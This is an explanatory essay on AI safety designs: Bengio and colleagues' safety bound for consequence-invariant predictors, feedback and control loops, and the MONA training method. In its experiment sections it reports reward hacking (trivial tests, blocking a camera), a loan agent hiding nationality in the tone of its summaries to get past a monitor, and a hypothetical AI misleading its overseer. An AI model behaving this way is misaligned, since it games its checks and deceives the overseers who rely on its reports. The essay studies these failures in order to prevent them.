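A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. If several answers would come true, it chooses among them by explicit criteria, and one permitted criterion is a lower predicted chance of harm. The scaffold might therefore publish 90% because that answer saves the company. This is still a choice to influence the founder's future, but people can audit the criteria behind it. Heitzig's smallest set would be another such criterion, one that favors neither success nor failure.

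Bengio and colleagues define invariance formally by relabelling future events in ways that leave the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in future coin tosses. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled version alike. A Predictor is itself invariant if its answers also stay the same. In one example, a number moves left or right at random, and published forecasts can nudge it. Swapping left and right turns a Predictor that steers the number towards +5 into one that steers it towards −5, so that Predictor isn't invariant. But a Predictor that steers towards 0 is unchanged by the swap and passes, so the test can't exclude every hidden goal.

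Feedback can also return more slowly, if developers add the outcomes of published answers to the data for a later training run. The next Predictor gets no reward for what its predecessor caused, but it learns from outcomes that its predecessor influenced, so it could drift as the price guide did.

### What the safety theorem assumes

Removing the reward for influence doesn't guarantee a safe Predictor, because training could produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of this. They choose a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A *guardrail* withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimate, would raise the risk of that harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if publishing the answers that pass the guardrail would still raise the risk by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They estimate that risk using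 the Bayesian posterior.

They then sort Predictors into bands with roughly equal loss, meaning that their answers are about equally far from the posterior. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous share. For example, if no band starts with more than one dangerous Predictor in a billion, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which any probability satisfies.

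The proof only averages over the bands, so the safety claim depends on the premises that dangerous Predictors are rare in every band and that training doesn't make them much more common there.

Harmful Predictors should be rare, the argument goes, because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it must wrongly approve 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

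Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network uses the same weights for every user, so one misconception about what harms people could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If the mistakes always occurred together, the share would be 1%. Error-correcting codes are also vulnerable to errors that occur together.

The argument for the second premise is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. Training could still favour them by accident, if whatever makes a Predictor dangerous also helps it fit the data. Consequence-invariance makes a large C_bad less likely but doesn't put an upper bound on it.

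Nobody has shown that either number is small for a real system, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They specify what the labelling of the training data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it, and they leave it to future work to test whether the Predictor would interpret statements as intended. Even if both premises hold, the theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, uncoordinated mistakes, or several Predictors that interact. It also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

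An experiment could refute the premise that dangerous Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from independent random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many within a narrow range of losses would show that they aren't rare in that range. Finding none would be much weaker evidence that they are rare, because a search can cover only a tiny part of the space of possible Predictors.

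## Weighing what is lost without feedback, and the designs in between

An AI that never observes the effects of its answers won't find out when one was wrong. How much harm this does depends mostly on how fast uncorrected errors grow.

### Fifty steps without looking

Suppose a machine should follow a line on the floor, and x is its distance from the line. At every step, x grows by a factor of 1.1 and the machine gets a random push, w, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The controller can add a correction, u:

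x_(t+1) = 1.1x_t + u_t + w_t

The machine starts on the line. An open-loop controller has to choose every correction in advance, and since the pushes average zero, it can't do better than zero each time. A closed-loop controller measures x perfectly and sets u to −1.1x, which cancels everything except the latest push.

Without correction, the standard deviation of x after n steps is √((1.21^n − 1) / 0.21).

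| Steps | Typical deviation without observation | With perfect observation and correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 14.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 256 | 1 |

The two controllers do equally well on the first step because there is nothing to correct yet. After 50 steps, the open-loop controller is typically 256 units off, while the other is still 1 unit off. More intelligence wouldn't help the open-loop controller, because it already has exact information about where the machine starts and how deviations grow. Its entire error comes from pushes that happen after it makes its plan. If each step instead shrank the deviation to 0.9 of its size, the open-loop controller's typical error would never exceed 2.3 units, and observation would be much less valuable.

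The pushes are errors in execution, such as a slipping wheel, but observation also corrects for errors in the model. Suppose deviations actually grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, but the closed-loop controller still subtracts 1.1x. The typical deviation rises only from 1 to 1.09, whereas without correction it reaches about 570 million after 50 steps. The rule fails only if the true factor reaches 2.1.

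Closed-loop control alone does not correct errors in the goal. If somebody painted the line in the wrong place, the controller keeps the machine on that line. Correcting the error takes a person who knows where the line should be, or a system designed to revise its goal.

This also assumes perfect measurement, which is optimistic. If each measurement is typically off by 10 units, the same rule keeps the deviation at about 11 units. During the first 17 steps, doing nothing would result in a smaller deviation.

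### Ellen's claim that alignment needs a control loop

Ellen argues that any method of keeping an AI aligned has to work as a control loop. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI's outputs have their real effects in a world too complex for the AI to model fully.
2. Small differences between the model and the world can grow, so the effects can move away from what anyone intended.
3. To stay aligned, the AI must therefore sense what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with its values, and act to correct the difference.
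4. It has to keep doing this, which makes it a feedback loop.
5. Any general limit on control loops is therefore also a limit on alignment.

Ellen thinks a loop is necessary but not enough, because each of the five stages in step 3 misses something and the losses multiply. If each stage handled 90% of what mattered and the losses were independent, the whole loop would handle 0.9^5, or about 59%.

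Whether 59% is enough depends on what the other 41% consists of. If the controller cancels only 59% of every deviation, the machine still stays within about 1.12 units of the line, because each round corrects most of the deviation left by the last. If the loop instead cannot detect 41% of the *kinds* of effect, as Ellen's argument requires, those effects grow as though there were no loop.

The word "any" in Ellen's claim is also too strong. Ellen first defines control as one system's ability to influence another so that it reaches a desired state, and a timer on a heater meets that definition. Ellen then adds that control requires both detection and correction, which makes every control method a loop by definition. Step 3 follows from the first two only if deviations grow for long enough to matter.

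Leake replies that a capable AI can design well from limited information. But better information about the starting point helps only modestly. If the machine starts 0.01 units off the line, that error alone passes 1 unit after 49 steps, and measuring the start ten times more accurately delays this by only about 24 steps.

A designer can do much better by changing the setting. Guide rails beside the line could turn the factor of 1.1 into 0.9, and the machine would then need no watching. Engineers similarly shape bridges so that vibrations die out. This is the best case for Leake's reply, but the designer has to understand the setting well enough to know where to put the rails.

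Leake's claim is therefore plausible for a proof, which outside events can't disrupt, and for a bridge, which lasts a long time but in a fairly stable setting. It's also plausible for a short task in an unstable setting, such as choosing a route for one delivery, because the task ends before errors grow much. Ellen's claim is plausible for running a country's economy for decades, where effects last and people keep reacting to them. For tasks like that, Leake also relies on a feedback loop, the one in the successor system.

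### People as a slower loop

A design can withhold feedback from the AI while the people in charge still receive it. If a bridge sways, the engineering firm can stiffen it without entering the problem into the program that drew it. But if the engineers add "it mustn't sway" to the question and run the program again, they restore a feedback loop that passes through them.

This loop is slower than an automatic one, and people can stop it at any round. How well it works depends on how often they check. If somebody corrects the machine on the floor only every tenth step, its typical deviation reaches 5.2 before each correction, compared with 256 if they correct it only every fiftieth step.

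*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions for fixing a system by *patching*, which means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward that encouraged it. The overseers must be able to tell that something went wrong. The designers must be able to fix it without breaking the system, and to switch off the old version and replace it. All of this must happen before any serious damage. These conditions usually hold for a program that prints bridge drawings. They are harder to meet for a system that handles complex tasks in real time, or one that has a reason to resist replacement.

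The human loop can also select for faults that people miss. Suppose 80% of the versions a firm might try would produce a drawing with a flaw that the engineers notice, 10% a flaw that they overlook, and 10% a sound drawing. The engineers try versions until a drawing passes. Compared with using the first version, this raises the chance of a sound drawing from 10% to 50%, so the review is well worth doing, but it also raises the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to 50%.

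Over many rounds, the same process can favour reassuring explanations, or flaws that take longer to appear than the firm waits. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They add that gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network, generally needs less data than evolution does. A team that reruns a program five times applies far less selection pressure than a training run with thousands of updates. The team can also reserve one inspection that it never uses to choose which version to keep. If drawings pass the usual checks but fail that inspection, the loop is probably selecting for hidden flaws.

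### MONA: short-sighted learning with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), a design between acting once and learning freely from results. It targets *multi-step reward hacking*. In reward hacking, a system gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. A hack is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when an agent disables a sensor and then exploits the blind spot.

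Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in a situation s that maximises the immediate reward plus all expected later rewards. MONA maximises only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this estimate without observing the action's results. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but the foresight in them comes from the overseer.

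Farquhar and colleagues use the path rule for causal influence diagrams to find that a MONA agent choosing an action can have an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval. It has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, because no path leads from them to anything it gets credit for now. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to influence all of these states and rewards.

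A MONA agent still observes the world and reacts to it. In the line-following example, a controller that minimises only the next deviation chooses −1.1x, the same rule that keeps the machine within about 1 unit of the line. Short-sighted learning doesn't reduce performance there, but it does when a good plan needs a step whose point the overseer doesn't see.

### The experiments

The first two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they assigned credit for them.

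In the coding task, the model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but wasn't told to check whether they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The dataset had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and the researchers trained each method ten times.

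After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. "return A" is eight characters shorter than "return sorted(A)", which raises the reward by 0.016. Test quality had a tenth of the weight of the code score, so if later rewards count in full, that gain outweighs a loss of up to 0.16 in the test-quality score. Under MONA, a gain on the second step, writing the code, can't offset a loss on the first, writing the tests. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by tests that neither agent had written.

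The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the incentives each method creates than of how well MONA would train a real coding assistant.

In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, Filan (2025) asked why MONA worked here, since a trivial test is correct and should score as well as a thorough one. Lindner answered that the model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, as a human would, and that the team hadn't run a version that rewarded only correctness. So MONA removed the pressure towards trivial tests, but the slightly higher scores probably led to thorough ones.

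In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

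The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 while a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The agent had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4 with or without the swap.

This is good evidence that the ordinary agent passed itself a hidden signal, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused it to hide the signal. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone.

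The third experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, used a four-by-four grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per step, for up to 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent didn't. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released for a version with a neural network, ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and MONA with none.

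MONA also removed camera blocking from an agent that started out always doing it, so it does more than steer exploration away from that behaviour. But the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly, sometimes with random noise added. Approval from such a policy already reflects good behaviour, so this was an easier case than the one MONA is meant for.

A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected agents trained the ordinary way to collude by taking turns to win for a penny. The agents tried several ways of signalling their limits but never settled on one, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

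### What short-sighted learning gives up

The overseer's understanding limits what a MONA agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult, if not impossible, to learn a move like move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is weaker than it looks. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators began to see its point. A panel of strong players might therefore have approved it, even though none of them would have played it. He suggests training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to see how far it surpasses the amateur. That would measure the loss much better than arguing about one move.

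In theory, a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from the next position. If the approval instead reflects how well the best possible player would do, MONA finds the best possible policy. Lindner expects MONA to produce agents well beyond human level, because people can recognise a good research proposal that they couldn't have written. That is plausible for proposals, but less so for plans whose value appears only after many steps.

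Designers can trade some safety for performance by letting the agent optimise over M steps. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon made the agent more competent and also more likely to block the camera. The trade isn't always smooth. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead with −91.

Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 against using MONA on the systems of the time. They expected people to detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all.

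### What MONA leaves in place

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, an agent could write code that looks up each test's input and prints the expected answer. A chatbot can flatter a user in a single reply. So designers must make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a system much more capable than its overseers.

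The agent also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a related objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. In this scenario, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves it because they imagine the finished book selling well, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. The approval then rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan, even though the training is short-sighted.

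Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it. The overseer would have to be good at predicting the result but bad at seeing how it came about. Filan suggested this might happen if the AI set up a company or a program to pursue some target, and the overseer could tell that it would hit the target but not what it would do on the way.

The risk grows as approval depends more on outcomes. The safest overseer asks whether a step would help them if they had to finish the task themselves, but this rules out many good steps. Farquhar and colleagues prefer that the overseer judge how useful the step is if the AI continues. They warn that a prediction market could be worse, because traders might spot the hidden nationality signal and correctly predict a high reward. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the real result and bases the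 reward on it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

They tested one of the riskier versions on the loan task. They had a frozen copy of a model finish each case and used its result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, so nationality affected the decisions again.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) began to test what happens when the overseer is a trained model. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the difference between these estimates was used as the approval. In the best reported run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA with ideal approval.

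The absence of hacking means little, because an agent that usually fails to push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage a hack that requires pushing in two. The run also had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges these limits. More training could make the agent competent or bring the hacking back, so the pilot doesn't settle whether MONA works with an imperfect, learned overseer.

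### Five designs compared

"Independent episodes with resets" can mean resetting only the AI, which clears its memory but leaves the world as the last episode left it, or resetting the world as well, which is usually possible only in a simulation or a laboratory. If somebody returns the machine on the floor to its line every ten steps, its typical deviation never exceeds 5.2, even if the controller observes nothing. Wiping the controller's memory every ten steps does not return the machine to its line.

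The table assumes that each design works as its builders intend.

| Design | What it cuts | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single action | Every path back to the AI | People who rerun it, and whatever its output sets going | The AI can't correct any error after it acts |
| Independent episodes, resetting only the AI | Context and memory between episodes | Observation within an episode, shared files, people, retraining, version choice | The AI repeats mistakes it has already made |
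| Frozen weights with observation | Training on results | Context, memory, shared files, people, version choice | Faults in the weights stay until somebody retrains the AI |
| MONA | Credit for later rewards during training | All the return paths, and the incentive to win approval for the current step | An overseer must judge the steps, and good plans they can't follow are lost |
| Full online learning | Nothing | Every path, including constant updates from results | Drift and incentives to change its own inputs are hardest to control |

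Unlike the other designs, MONA removes an incentive but leaves the feedback paths open. A MONA agent's outputs can still change its later inputs, and its behaviour can still drift if developers retrain it on the results. MONA therefore combines well with frozen weights, which prevent that retraining but don't change the goals the agent has already learned. Neither method addresses an outer loop that selects between agents, which is the problem context swapping was meant to solve.

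Many products lose surprisingly little if the model's weights are frozen but it can still observe the results of its actions. Without monthly fine-tuning or permission to edit the help page, the support assistant could still read each customer's replies and correct misunderstandings as they arose. It would repeat some mistakes every day, but a mistake like the cookie advice could no longer spread through the page into its weights, and the staff could look for repeated complaints and correct the page themselves.
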